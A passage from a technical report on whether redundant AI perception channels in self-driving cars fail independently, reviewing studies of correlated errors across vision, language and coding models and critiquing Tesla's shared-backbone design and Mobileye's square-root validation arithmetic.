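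Developers can also make a network more resistant by training it on perturbed images, but not while its backbone stays frozen. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, a vision-language model with a frozen SigLIP encoder, which would need complete retraining. The paper proposes processing the image before it reaches the encoder instead. For fully fine-tuned models, *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) found existing defences ineffective, partly because the new task's images differ from those used in pretraining.

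### Failures that somebody chooses

Error correlation describes how often two channels fail together on inputs that arise in ordinary use. An attacker can choose inputs that hardly ever arise in ordinary use and on which both channels fail. Let q be the share of pedestrians who appear with the attacker's pattern, s the chance that both channels miss such a pedestrian, and J the joint failure rate for everyone else. The overall joint failure rate is

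(1 − q) · J + q · s.

Suppose each channel independently misses 1 ordinary pedestrian in 1,000, so that J is 1 in a million, and let s be 0.9. A test set without the pattern (q = 0) gives an error correlation of zero, so the channels look perfectly redundant. If 1 pedestrian in 100,000 appears with the pattern, the joint failure rate rises tenfold, to 10 in a million. The correlation over all pedestrians is only about 0.009, but both channels miss nine out of ten pedestrians where the attacker has placed the pattern.

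More test driving does not solve this. A test set may also lack fog, but a developer can estimate from weather records how often cars will drive through it. Nobody can estimate q that way, because it depends on what the attacker decides to do, and attackers have a reason to repeat an attack that works. Chance failures are scattered over time and place, but one pattern could affect every car with the same backbone on the same day, including cars from different manufacturers. Wang and colleagues compare this with flaws in popular software libraries, where a lack of diversity makes a single attack more powerful.

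A different backbone in the second channel would help here, even if it hardly lowered the correlation of ordinary errors. The two channels can't fail together more often than the more resistant one fails. In Musso and colleagues' figures, a perturbation designed for CLIP fooled each of several heads on at least 98% of pictures, so two channels with such heads on CLIP would fail together on roughly 96% or more. If one channel used DINOv2 instead, both would fail on at most about 10% of pictures with a perturbation designed for CLIP, and about 31% with one designed for DINOv2. A perturbation designed for both backbones might fool both channels more often. Wang and colleagues raised this possibility when they proposed, but did not test, combining classifiers from separate upstream models as a defence.

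Most of these experiments altered image files directly. Someone attacking a car would usually have to put the pattern into the scene, where distance, angle and light change how it looks. Gu and colleagues' Post-it note is the only physical test. The conference talk *The Cost of Learning from the Best* extends the claim of inherited weakness to object detectors and mentions autonomous driving, but its published summary contains no measurements. A visual pattern that defeats two camera channels would leave a radar's measurements unchanged if the radar channel does not depend on the camera's features.

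## Whether models of different origin fail on different inputs

A second backbone makes it harder for one adversarial pattern to defeat both channels. As for ordinary errors, image classifiers trained on different data and in different ways fail together less often than those trained alike, but still far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Results for language models are less consistent. In one study, models from two companies made more similar mistakes than two models from the same company.

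### Eighty-two image classifiers

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 models that classify ImageNet pictures. It paired a ResNet-50 with models that differed from it to increasing degrees. The smallest difference was a new set of random starting weights, followed by new training settings, a new architecture, a new training objective and finally a new training dataset. The main comparison includes only models with an accuracy of 74% to 78%, so that differences in quality are not mistaken for differences in origin.

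For each pair they counted the pictures that exactly one model classified correctly, which they call error inconsistency. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the inconsistency is I, the sum p₁ + p₂ counts every joint failure twice and every single failure once. Hence

joint failure rate = (p₁ + p₂ − I) / 2.

For two ResNet-50s that differ only in their random starting weights, this gives (23.5% + 23.8% − 8.5%) / 2, or 19.4%. The last two columns of the table follow from the published figures in the same way:

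| Paired with the base ResNet-50 | Main difference | Accuracy | Exactly one correct | Both wrong | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | Random starting weights | 76.2% | 8.5% | 19.4% | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50 with smoothed labels | Training settings | 76.2% | 9.1% | 19.1% | 0.75 |
| DPN-68 | Architecture | 76.3% | 11.4% | 17.9% | 0.68 |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 75.6% | 12.8% | 17.6% | 0.65 |
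| CLIP-S, with a head trained on ImageNet | Dataset and objective | 75.7% | 16.9% | 15.5% | 0.54 |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Dataset and objective, no ImageNet training | 75.5% | 23.0% | 12.5% | 0.37 |

ALIGN learned from web pictures and their captions. It was used zero-shot, meaning it matched each test picture to the category names without any training on ImageNet's labels. Averaging its outputs with the ResNet-50's gave 83.4% accuracy, about seven points more than the ResNet-50 alone. Two ResNet-50s together reached only 77.3%.

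If the ResNet-50 and ALIGN failed independently, both would be wrong on about 5.8% of pictures. The actual rate of shared errors exceeds the rate expected under independence by about 14 percentage points for the two ResNet-50s and about 7 for the ResNet-50 with ALIGN, so about half of the excess remains even when the ResNet-50 is paired with the model most different from it.

The steps are also less orderly for individual models than on average. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet had an inconsistency of 14.7% with the base model, which is higher than SimCLR's. A smaller transformer pretrained on a larger edition of ImageNet, which counts as a change of dataset, had an inconsistency of only 12.5%. Only four models with a new dataset fall within the accuracy range, and the two least like the ResNet-50 were both zero-shot. As Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge, a new dataset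 usually came with a new objective and architecture too, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the data.

Zero-shot ALIGN is a poor stand-in for a second perception channel, because both channels would normally train on labelled driving scenes. When the researchers trained a head for ALIGN on ImageNet, its accuracy rose to 84.7%. By the same calculation, its error correlation with the ResNet-50 rose from 0.37 to 0.48. Here again, the higher correlation came with a lower joint failure rate, which fell from 12.5% to 11.0% because ALIGN now made fewer errors of every kind.

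Differences in training data can also give models different strengths. CLIP-S did better on human-made objects, and the ResNet-50 did better on animals and other natural subjects. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that this is because the two datasets were collected independently and in very different ways. Models that differed only in architecture also had different strengths, but these did not follow categories like those. Across six models, the researchers found little relation between the CKA similarity of the features and the consistency of the errors, so models whose features converge as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts may still make different errors.

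### What happens when the partner is stronger

The study also includes models well above the main accuracy range. The table shows how many of each model's own errors the ResNet-50 makes as well, again calculated from the published figures:

| Model | Accuracy | Share of its errors that the ResNet-50 also makes |
|---|---|---|
| ALIGN, zero-shot | 75.5% | 51% |
| CLIP-S, trained head | 75.7% | 64% |
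| ALIGN, trained head | 84.7% | 72% |
| ViT-G/14 | 88.9% | 75% |
| MPL | 90.2% | 81% |

MPL learned partly from JFT-300M, a very large collection of photographs that the ResNet-50 never used. The ResNet-50 still correctly classifies only about a fifth of the images that MPL gets wrong, about the same share as for images that another ResNet-50 gets wrong. A strong model gets few images wrong, and a weaker model of different origin gets most of those wrong too. Some of these images probably have doubtful labels, which would make any good model appear wrong.

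Avoiding about a fifth of MPL's failures may still be worthwhile. MPL fails on 9.8% of pictures, and both models fail together on about 7.9%. Averaging their outputs loses this benefit and lowers accuracy from MPL's 90.2% to 89.0%. A car that brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian would keep the benefit.

### Families of vision-language models

Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 models that answer questions about pictures. They belong to eight families, such as Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and Molmo. The study correlated the scores of every pair of models, question by question:

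| Test | Questions | Correlation within families | Correlation across families | Effective number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, general questions | 20,001 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 2.9 |
| TextVQA, reading text in pictures | 5,000 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 3.6 |
| GQA, reasoning about scenes | 12,578 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 2.5 |

The last column condenses all the correlations into one number. It would be 17 if the models' errors were uncorrelated and 1 if they were identical. When every pair of M models has the same correlation r, the number is

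M / (1 + (M − 1) · r²).

If 17 models all came from different families and were correlated at r = 0.53, the level Bugaud measured across families on VQAv2, the formula would give 3.1 effective voters instead of 2.9. Nearly all the lost independence comes from what the families have in common, such as the questions themselves.

This number summarises pairs of models, so it does not show how often all of them fail together. On 1.1% of VQAv2 questions, none of the 17 models answered correctly. If their errors were independent, this would almost never happen, because most of the models were right about 80% of the time.

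Bugaud's comparison cannot separate the effect of sharing a checkpoint from the effect of the similar training data, architectures and pretraining methods within a family, because its within-family average mixes models that share weights with models that don't. Three of the five Qwen2.5-VL models are differently fine-tuned 7B versions, and the two Molmo entries are one 8B model with different prompts. But InternVL2 and InternVL3 are separate releases, which scored 77.5% and 60.6% on VQAv2.

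Unequal accuracy distorts the comparison as well. If one model errs at rate p₁ and a weaker one at rate p₂, their error correlation cannot exceed

√[ p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) ].

If two models have error rates of 14% and 40%, the correlation between their errors cannot exceed about 0.49, even if the weaker model fails on every question the stronger one gets wrong. This limit is approximate here because the tests give partial credit. The pool contains such pairs. On VQAv2, the best Molmo model scored 86.3%, while Phi-4, the only member of its family, scored 60.4%. Families of equal accuracy might therefore differ from one another less than the table suggests.

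Adding more models from the same family improved the vote little. An accuracy-weighted vote of the best model from each of the eight families scored 86.6% on VQAv2, compared with 86.7% for all 17 models. The two pools did equally well on GQA. On TextVQA the full pool was 0.7 points better, probably because the large Qwen2.5-VL family is unusually good at reading text.

### When two language models are both wrong

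*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested language models on multiple-choice questions, partly to examine whether models built from the same components are more likely to produce correlated outputs. It calls this the component-sharing hypothesis and traces it to Bommasani and colleagues (2022). When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard (13% expected by chance) and 60% on another (33% expected by chance).

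The study then estimated how shared origin and accuracy related to how often two models agreed on wrong answers. On the leaderboard with 349 models, a common developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement and a common base architecture with 7.6. On the leaderboard with 71 models, a common developer was associated with only 2.2 points more, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. On that leaderboard, two such models from different companies would be expected to agree more often than two average models from the same company.

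These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail, not how often both fail (the joint failure rate). They matter for a car that compares its channels' outputs, because the comparison cannot detect an error when both channels give the same wrong output.

Different brand names are also weak evidence that two models have different origins. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, yet the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. A carmaker that buys channels from two suppliers could likewise be unable to tell whether their models share an origin unless both suppliers disclose what the models were built on.

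### Programs written by different models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They gave 23 models the same anti-missile specification and had each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of these never failed on a million further inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

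That ratio of 3.7 is lower than the factor of ten among the students because one program failed on 10,469 inputs. Even if failures were independent, other programs' failures would often have coincided with that program's, and about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences involve it. Without it, the ratio would be above ten.

The agents ran in five systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of same-system pairs and 55% of cross-system pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The failures had no positive correlation in 12% of same-system pairs and 32% of cross-system pairs.

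Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Models from several vendors made this mistake without sharing code, though Ron and colleagues note that the models may have had overlapping training texts and lineages.

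Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that drop comes from outvoting the worst program, since the other 47 failed only 173 times on average. Voting helped little against the common mistake, since at the 95th percentile groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, compared with 429 for single programs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered more ground, with twelve models, five programming languages and 224 contest problems. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then measured how far each remaining pair's shared failures exceeded the number expected by chance. Their measure z is related to the ordinary error correlation r by

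z = r · √(T − 1),

where T is the number of tests. The average z was 2.04 on ordinary inputs. With ten such tests per problem, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. Programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than programs from different models, or about 0.12 on the correlation scale, which is close to the gap between families in Bugaud's results.

On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the average z rose to 3.39. Part of that increase arose because z grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about 20 edge cases. The underlying correlation rose less, to nearly 0.8. The gap between same-model and different-model pairs widened to roughly 0.18, so a second model helped slightly more on edge cases, even though failures there were more correlated overall.

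Nogueira and colleagues also compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement expected if programs failed independently. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the expected improvement when they came from at least two models, and 24% when they all came from one. But the single-model groups were more reliable overall, at 0.94 compared with 0.91. The groups were not matched for model strength, so this does not show that mixing models reduces reliability.

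### An auditor from another family

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave language models 300 claims with passages of evidence and had them judge each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough information. In a more elaborate procedure, some models proposed quotations for and against the claim, and an auditor decided what each quotation showed without seeing the proposers' interpretation.

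The researchers expected an auditor from another model family to share fewer errors with the proposers' model. They tested this on claims that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model had misjudged on its own, counting only those on which the procedure reached a verdict. With the same Qwen model as auditor, 24 of 52 verdicts (46%) were wrong. With Google's Gemma model as auditor, 32 of 59 (54%) were wrong. The difference is within the margin of uncertainty, but it doesn't suggest that using an auditor from another family helps.

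When the models judged claims alone, the large Qwen model and Gemma made very similar errors. Their error consistency, which is nearly the same as error correlation for models of similar accuracy, was 0.78, compared with 0.52 between the large Qwen model and a smaller one from the same family. The large Qwen model and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

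Caution seems to explain much of this similarity. Both larger models often answered that there was not enough information, and each recognised only 44 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 72 for the small Qwen model. The researchers had developed the prompt with the small model, so a different prompt might have changed the pattern. Two perception channels with unrelated backbones could also miss the same pedestrians if both need strong evidence before reporting one. Lowering one channel's threshold might then reduce joint misses more than replacing its backbone.

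### How much dependence remains

Four of the studies can be put on roughly the same scale of error correlation:

| Study | Task | Models of similar origin | Models of different origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues | Classifying photographs | 0.76 | 0.54 with a trained head, 0.37 zero-shot |
| Bugaud | Answering questions about pictures | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Writing programs | about 0.8 | about 0.7 |
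| Pavlíček and colleagues | Checking claims | 0.52 | 0.78 |

When two models are equally accurate, they fail together more often than independent models would by an amount proportional to the correlation between their failures. In the first three studies, between half and about 85% of this excess remains when the models have different origins. The lower figure depends on a zero-shot model. For vision models more like the channels in a car, about 70% to 80% remains. Gottschalk and colleagues' small networks, trained on separate data, had correlations in the same range.

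The fact-checking result suggests the opposite, but it rests on a few pairs of models and a tendency that the larger ones shared. "Similar origin" also means something different in each row: the same training recipe with new random starting weights, the same product family, or several answers from one model.

Studies of whether stronger models fail more alike have also measured different things, so their results can differ without conflicting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared which wrong answers models gave, and found that accurate models were more likely to choose the same one. Nogueira and colleagues compared which inputs models failed on, and found that strong models' failures were less like those of other models. The limit that unequal failure rates place on correlation matters here too. If a strong program fails 1 test in 10 and a weak one fails 5 in 10, their correlation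 cannot exceed 0.33, even when the weak program also fails every test the strong one fails.

None of these experiments varies the shared checkpoint and the shared training data separately, but two image studies together allow a rough estimate. When Sadrtdinov and colleagues replaced a shared checkpoint with ones pretrained separately on the same data, the lower bound on the CIFAR-100 joint failure rate fell by about a sixth. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues replaced the second ResNet-50 in a pair with CLIP-S and a trained head, which changed both the data and the objective, joint failures fell by about a fifth. If both reductions applied to one pair of channels, using a separate upstream model with different training data would prevent about a third of joint failures. The tasks differ, and the first figure comes from lower bounds, so the true share could be well above or below a third.

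Models in these studies also failed far more often than a pedestrian detector can be allowed to. If correlations of 0.76 and 0.54 held for channels that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, two channels with similar training would both miss about 760 pedestrians in a million, and two with different training would both miss about 540, compared with 1 for independent channels. Nobody has published such correlations for rare failures on the road, and MPL's results suggest that the errors a strong model still makes may be the ones it is most likely to share with other models. Both models received the same picture in all the image experiments, so none of these experiments shows what a second sensor would add.

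## Claims of independent perception in driving systems

In Tesla's design, many perception functions use features from one camera backbone. Mobileye instead gives one channel only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and it relies on the two channels' failures being independent so that it can shorten its testing.

### One backbone, many heads

Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's vision team, described the company's network at its AI Day in 2021. Each of the car's eight cameras delivered about 36 images a second. A backbone turned each image into features at several resolutions, and a further stage combined them so that the network could use the wider scene to interpret small details. For example, a smudge is more likely to be a distant car if it lies where the highway vanishes. Separate heads then used these features to detect cars, traffic lights, lane lines and other things. Tesla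 called the design a HydraNet.

The main reason for sharing a backbone is computing time. In an earlier talk, Karpathy said that Tesla's system had almost 100 tasks and could not run a separate network for each. If a backbone takes 10 milliseconds per image and a head takes 0.1, a hundred separate networks would need about a second per image, while one backbone with a hundred heads would need 20 milliseconds. At 36 images a second, only the shared backbone would be fast enough.

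Tasks can also help one another during training. According to *Tesla Autopilot Technology Architecture Interpretation*, EatElephant's second-hand summary of several Karpathy talks, training on five tasks at once could give better features even when the car used only three of them. Tesla's engineers shared many early features between lane detection and drivable-road detection, but fewer for moving objects and traffic lights. Karpathy gave a workshop talk on such choices, *Multi-Task Learning in the Wilderness*, which Morris (2019) reported on in *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot*.

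The design also let engineers work on one task without disturbing the others. They often saved the backbone's features to disk and trained only the heads, and occasionally retrained the whole network. Between full retrainings the backbone was frozen, so the heads shared the same blind spots.

By 2021 Tesla had gone further and fed all eight cameras into a single network with a memory of recent images, partly because a long vehicle can span five cameras, none of which sees all of it. The cameras were therefore no longer separate paths either. These talks cover Tesla's software only up to 2021, so they don't show how much of it is still used in the cars on sale now.

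### Two heads that agree

Agreement between two heads may be weak evidence that an obstacle is real if they share features, because a fault in those features can mislead both. Suppose one head draws a box around an apparent obstacle, and another, which marks where the car can drive, leaves out the same patch of road. Suppose also that 1 patch in 100 holds an obstacle, and that each head flags 99% of the patches with obstacles and 1% of the empty ones. When one head flags a patch, the chance that the obstacle is real is 50%. If the heads' false alarms are independent, a flag from the second head raises the chance to 99%. But if a fault in the shared features causes most false alarms, so that the second head repeats 90% of the first one's, the second flag raises the chance only to about 52%.

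The two heads' agreement that the road is clear has the same weakness, with worse consequences. If the shared model produces the same features for a pedestrian as for an empty road, neither head will detect the pedestrian.

A second head is still useful against errors that arise after the backbone. A head trained to find drivable road may exclude an overturned lorry that the object head can't identify, because it only has to classify the lorry as not road. This works if the backbone's features distinguish the lorry from road.

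Running the same network on both chips of Tesla's computer and comparing the outputs reveals only a calculation error in one chip. The comparison does not reveal an error the network learned, because identical copies share it.

### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye calls its two-channel design "True Redundancy". In a 2020 post, it described a separate fleet of development cars for each channel. The finished vehicle combines the two channels, with the camera channel as the main one. Volkswagen's ID.Buzz AD, a robotaxi the two companies are testing together, has 13 cameras, nine lidars and five imaging radars, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*.

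Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compares the arrangement to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. The comparison works for software crashes, but neither phone could make calls in a place without reception.

Each channel in Mobileye's True Redundancy system is supposed to build a full model of the scene. Neither radar nor lidar measures the colour of a traffic light, and Mobileye does not explain in its descriptions of the system how the radar-lidar channel obtains it. If that channel cannot obtain the colour, the two channels are redundant for obstacles but not for traffic lights.

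Mobileye also claims a large reduction in the validation data it needs. Its technology page, *True Redundancy*, describes a reduction from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. The 2020 post gives a much smaller reduction, from "millions" of hours to tens of thousands.

### The square-root arithmetic

The larger figure assumes that a car must average 100 million hours between perception failures that could cause a crash. If the car drives for T hours without such a failure, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the average is at least about T/3. Testing the whole system directly would therefore take about 300 million hours.

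Now let each of two channels fail with probability p in any given hour, and let the car fail only if both do. If the failures are independent, the target requires

p² = 1/100,000,000, so p = 1/10,000.

Each channel has to average only 10,000 hours between failures, and showing this takes about 30,000 hours. Mobileye's two figures are therefore consistent if the channels are independent.

Weast (2020) published the same calculation for Intel, which then owned Mobileye, in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*. Two channels that each average 10,000 hours between failures average 100 million together, and he estimated that 100 test cars could check one channel in a few months. He is right that 10,000 is the square root of 100 million, but some of his comparisons are wrong. Ten million hours at 30 miles an hour is 300 million miles, not 30 billion, and 100 million hours is 2,000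 times his figure for human drivers (one injury crash in 50,000 hours), not 10,000 times.

The choice of an hour is arbitrary, however. A channel that fails once in 10,000 hours fails in 1 minute out of 600,000. If two failures must fall in the same minute to count as joint, squaring that probability gives an average of 6 billion hours between joint failures, 60 times as long as Weast's hourly figure. The right interval is however long a failure stays dangerous. The hourly figure is cautious for brief failures, but even a weak correlation between the channels has a much larger effect than the choice of interval.

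### How little correlation it takes

The joint-failure formula shows what happens when the channels' hourly failures are correlated:

| Error correlation | Average hours between joint failures, if each channel fails once in 10,000 hours | Average hours each channel needs for a joint target of 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 50 million | 16,000 |
| 0.001 | 9 million | 100,000 |
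| 0.01 | 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 10 million |

Each channel must be tested for about three times the hours in the last column, so "tens of thousands" is right for correlations up to about 0.0001. At 0.01, each channel needs 3 million hours, and Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations even that low are rare in nature. Adding a third channel does not solve the problem. Their most favourable case, with three independent channels, any one of which is enough, requires about 1.5 million labelled frames. Correlations of 0.01 raise that to about 5 billion.

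The shorter tests cannot reveal the correlation either. Even with a correlation of 0.1, about three in four tests in which both channels record the same 30,000 hours of driving would contain no joint failure. Testing the channels on separate fleets provides even less evidence, because it can show how often each channel fails but not how often both fail on the same scene.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of validation methods, notes that redundancy can reduce the testing needed for each channel, but that developers must either verify independence or include the dependence in their statistics. Its binomial model treats sensor errors as independent. Its beta-binomial model allows dependence by letting the chance of failure vary between situations, much as difficulty does in Eckhardt and Lee's model, so it can represent fog that impairs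 several sensors at once. Developers still have to find out how large that variation is.

### The 2017 case for independence

The reasoning behind True Redundancy goes back to Mobileye's 2017 safety paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It proposes three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous, and it allows some dependence between them. The probability that any two fail together may be up to a constant c times the product of their separate failure probabilities.

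A majority can be wrong only if at least two subsystems are. There are three pairs, and each fails together with probability at most cp², so the vote misses a danger with probability at most 3cp². The same bound applies to false alarms about dangers that do not exist, which can make a car brake hard at speed. Together they give

probability of a dangerous error ≤ 6cp².

With p at 1 in 100,000 per hour and c = 1, the bound is 0.6 in a billion, just inside the paper's target of 1 in a billion. This is why about 100,000 hours of data could replace a billion. But "approximate" independence is still a very strict condition here. The bound exceeds the target once c rises above about 1.7, which at this failure rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.000007. A correlation of 0.01 makes c about 1,000 and the bound 600 times the target.

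The paper defends the condition by pointing to how the sensors work. Radar copes with bad weather but can report false obstacles near metal, while a camera handles metal better but bad weather worse. Fog and heavy rain disturb both camera and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects, while the lidar may detect ghosts, which are false objects caused by reflections from droplets. The paper counts misses and ghosts separately, so these errors do not coincide. It also predicts that the car will slow down in such conditions, which makes needless braking less dangerous.

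These are good reasons to expect a low correlation, and much better than any reason to expect one from adding a second camera backbone. But the correlation can't be calculated from them, and they concern the sensors, not the networks that interpret the measurements. The paper also describes a road map built from what the camera software in many cars detects. If both channels relied on that map, an error in it would affect both, even though their sensors differ.

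### Later versions of the architecture

Mobileye has since replaced the majority vote for decisions with more than two possible answers. As Mobileye explains in an article on its driving AI, three systems might propose turning left, turning right and going straight, which leaves no majority. In the new scheme, a "primary" system proposes an answer and a "guardian" checks it. If the guardian rejects the proposal, the car uses the answer from a third system, the "fallback".

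A presentation by Mobileye includes a theorem that this scheme is about as reliable as a majority vote. If each system fails with probability ε, the whole scheme fails with probability on the order of ε², because a wrong answer requires at least two failures, just as in a vote of three. Either the primary errs and the guardian approves its answer, or the guardian rejects the primary's answer, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback errs. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the combined error rate is about 3 in a million. The theorem again assumes independent failures. If the guardian approved a tenth of the primary's errors because both had the same weakness, those errors alone would add about 100 in a million.

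Mobileye's safety target has also changed. aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarises a later Mobileye paper that sets out two principles. The system must go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and it must not take unreasonable risks, with the provider disclosing which risks it considers unreasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's (2024) blog post on the same subject, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, describes the time between failures as a key benchmark so far.

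It is far easier to test directly whether a car is as safe as a human driver. Weast gives a human rate of one injury crash in 50,000 hours, so 150,000 hours without such a crash would show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as good, whether or not its channels are independent. For fatal crashes, at the 2017 paper's rate of one per million hours, the requirement is 3 million hours. The square-root argument is essential only for much stricter targets. Weast supports such targets by pointing out that a million cars, each 20 times as safe as a human driver, would still crash about once an hour between them.

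In May 2026 Mobileye announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing organisation, had certified its safety approach for Level 4. Such a certificate is useful, but it does not measure how often two channels fail together.

### What channels with different sensors can still share

Perception channels with separate sensors can still share an upstream model. A lidar returns points in space, which a developer can project onto a flat image whose brightness represents distance. The same backbone, pretrained on photographs, can then process both this image and the camera's. This reduces the need for labelled lidar data, but it means the camera and lidar channels descend from one checkpoint.

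How much a shared pretrained model matters depends on the fault. Dark clothing hides a pedestrian from the camera but does not change the distance the lidar measures, so a weakness in detecting dark clothing would do little harm in the lidar channel. A weak response to thin upright shapes could affect both channels, because the shape appears in both the camera and lidar images. Nobody seems to have published joint failure rates for driving channels that share a pretrained model.

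Training labels can pass errors from one channel to another more directly. Annotating lidar points by hand is slow, so a developer may let a strong camera network label recordings and train the lidar network to find the same objects. Suppose the camera network never labels people lying on the road, who make up 10 pedestrians in a million. A lidar network trained on these labels learns to treat such people as road surface, even though the sensor measured them correctly. If the camera channel has the same gap, both channels miss all 10, whereas two independent channels that each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 would both miss only 1 in a million. Scattered label mistakes do less harm, because the lidar network is still trained on many similar people with correct labels.

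Companies disclose little that would settle these questions. Mobileye describes which sensors each channel uses and how it developed the channels in separate fleets, and its presentation lists redundancy in algorithms as well as sensors. But in the 2017 paper, the 2020 post and the technology page, Mobileye does not name the checkpoints behind each channel or the source of its labels, and it gives no measured joint failure rate. It is quite possible that the two channels share no upstream model, but an outsider can't tell whether they do.

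### Encoder branches that meet in one network

Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose building redundancy into a single transformer by giving it a separate encoder for each kind of sensor data, such as camera images and lidar points. The network combines the encoders' features in one shared space, and decoders turn the result into object boxes or driving commands. Kirchner and colleagues write that the independence of the encoders "structurally parallels" ISO 26262's requirement of freedom from common-cause failures.

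The parallel holds when a sensor fails completely. If the camera stops working, the lidar encoder can still supply features, and the car may manage with less information. Kirchner and colleagues rightly add that the remaining sensors must provide enough information for the task.

The claim of independence fails where the sensor branches meet. An encoder cannot detect a pedestrian without the shared stages after it, so by the definition of a channel it is only part of one. A fault in the fusion stage or a decoder affects the output regardless of which sensor the information came from. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that when a network fuses all the sensors, a developer can only test it directly, because it has no separate subsystems whose failure rates could be multiplied.

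Kirchner and colleagues also compare the fusion to the voting in traditional safety systems, but fusion can let one confident mistake outweigh a correct measurement. Suppose the network scores a pedestrian by a weighted average, where a positive score means "present". The camera features contribute −2 and the lidar features +3. If the network gives the camera a weight of 0.9, the score is

0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 3 = −1.5,

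and it misses the pedestrian. A car with two complete channels that brakes when either reports a pedestrian would have stopped.

Kirchner and colleagues outline an implementation that keeps the two sensors less separate than their concept does. It projects the lidar points onto the camera's image plane, fills the gaps to make a dense depth image and aligns this with the camera image. One standard vision transformer then processes the combined data. A calibration error would put the lidar's measurements in the wrong place in the image, and any weakness of the transformer would affect the processing of both sensors' data. Kirchner and colleagues count compatibility with existing pretrained vision-language models as an advantage, but using one would also give both sensors a common upstream model. They report no experiments and leave it to future work to verify that the representations are independent.

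### Three driving systems in the same simulated traffic

Fu and colleagues tested complete channels from separate developers. They ran Baidu's Apollo 5.0, the parking version of the open-source Autoware.Auto, and comma.ai's openpilot through the same simulated scenes. All the scenes were set at one crossroads with clear weather and green lights. Ten had random traffic, and one had a single car turning left ahead. The computer could not run the three systems together, so they ran one after another. A script ignored the systems' commands and drove the car identically each time, so all three faced the same situations.

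They found 42 insufficiencies in total:

| Insufficiency | Apollo | Autoware.Auto | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Ghost object | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong position, size or type of object | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong prediction of an object's path | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong drivable area | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong location of the car itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Apollo was the most capable overall, but Autoware did better in some scenes. When a cyclist crossed quickly in front of the car, Apollo detected the bicycle only after it had passed, whereas Autoware had tracked it since it reached the crossroads. In another scene, Apollo overestimated the size of the car ahead, which could cause needless braking, while Autoware estimated it correctly.

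Both systems used lidar in the cyclist case. Apollo could also combine it with a camera, but the standard simulator setup detected objects with lidar alone. Apollo interpreted the lidar data with neural networks, while Autoware grouped nearby points by distance. A different method was therefore enough to catch this miss without a different sensor. Although this is a single event, it fits the advice of Gleirscher and colleagues to build one channel without AI.

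The results support Fu and colleagues' hypothesis that some channels sometimes fail when others don't. This is a much weaker claim than independence, since two channels with an error correlation of 0.6 would also satisfy it. Fu and colleagues did not report how often two systems missed the same object, or compare systems with and without a common upstream model. The systems were also built for different places (city streets, car parks and highways), so some of the differences reflect what each system was able to do.

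Simulator tests by Fu and colleagues revealed a common cause of failure unrelated to pretraining. When the graphics processor was overloaded, it could drop a video frame, and the driving system then missed one or more objects. Fu and colleagues moved the simulator to a second machine for demanding scenes, but they warn that a busy junction could overload a car's own computer in the same way. If two channels shared that computer, both could lose frames in the busiest scenes.

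## When the driver, its checker and its tests come from one upstream model

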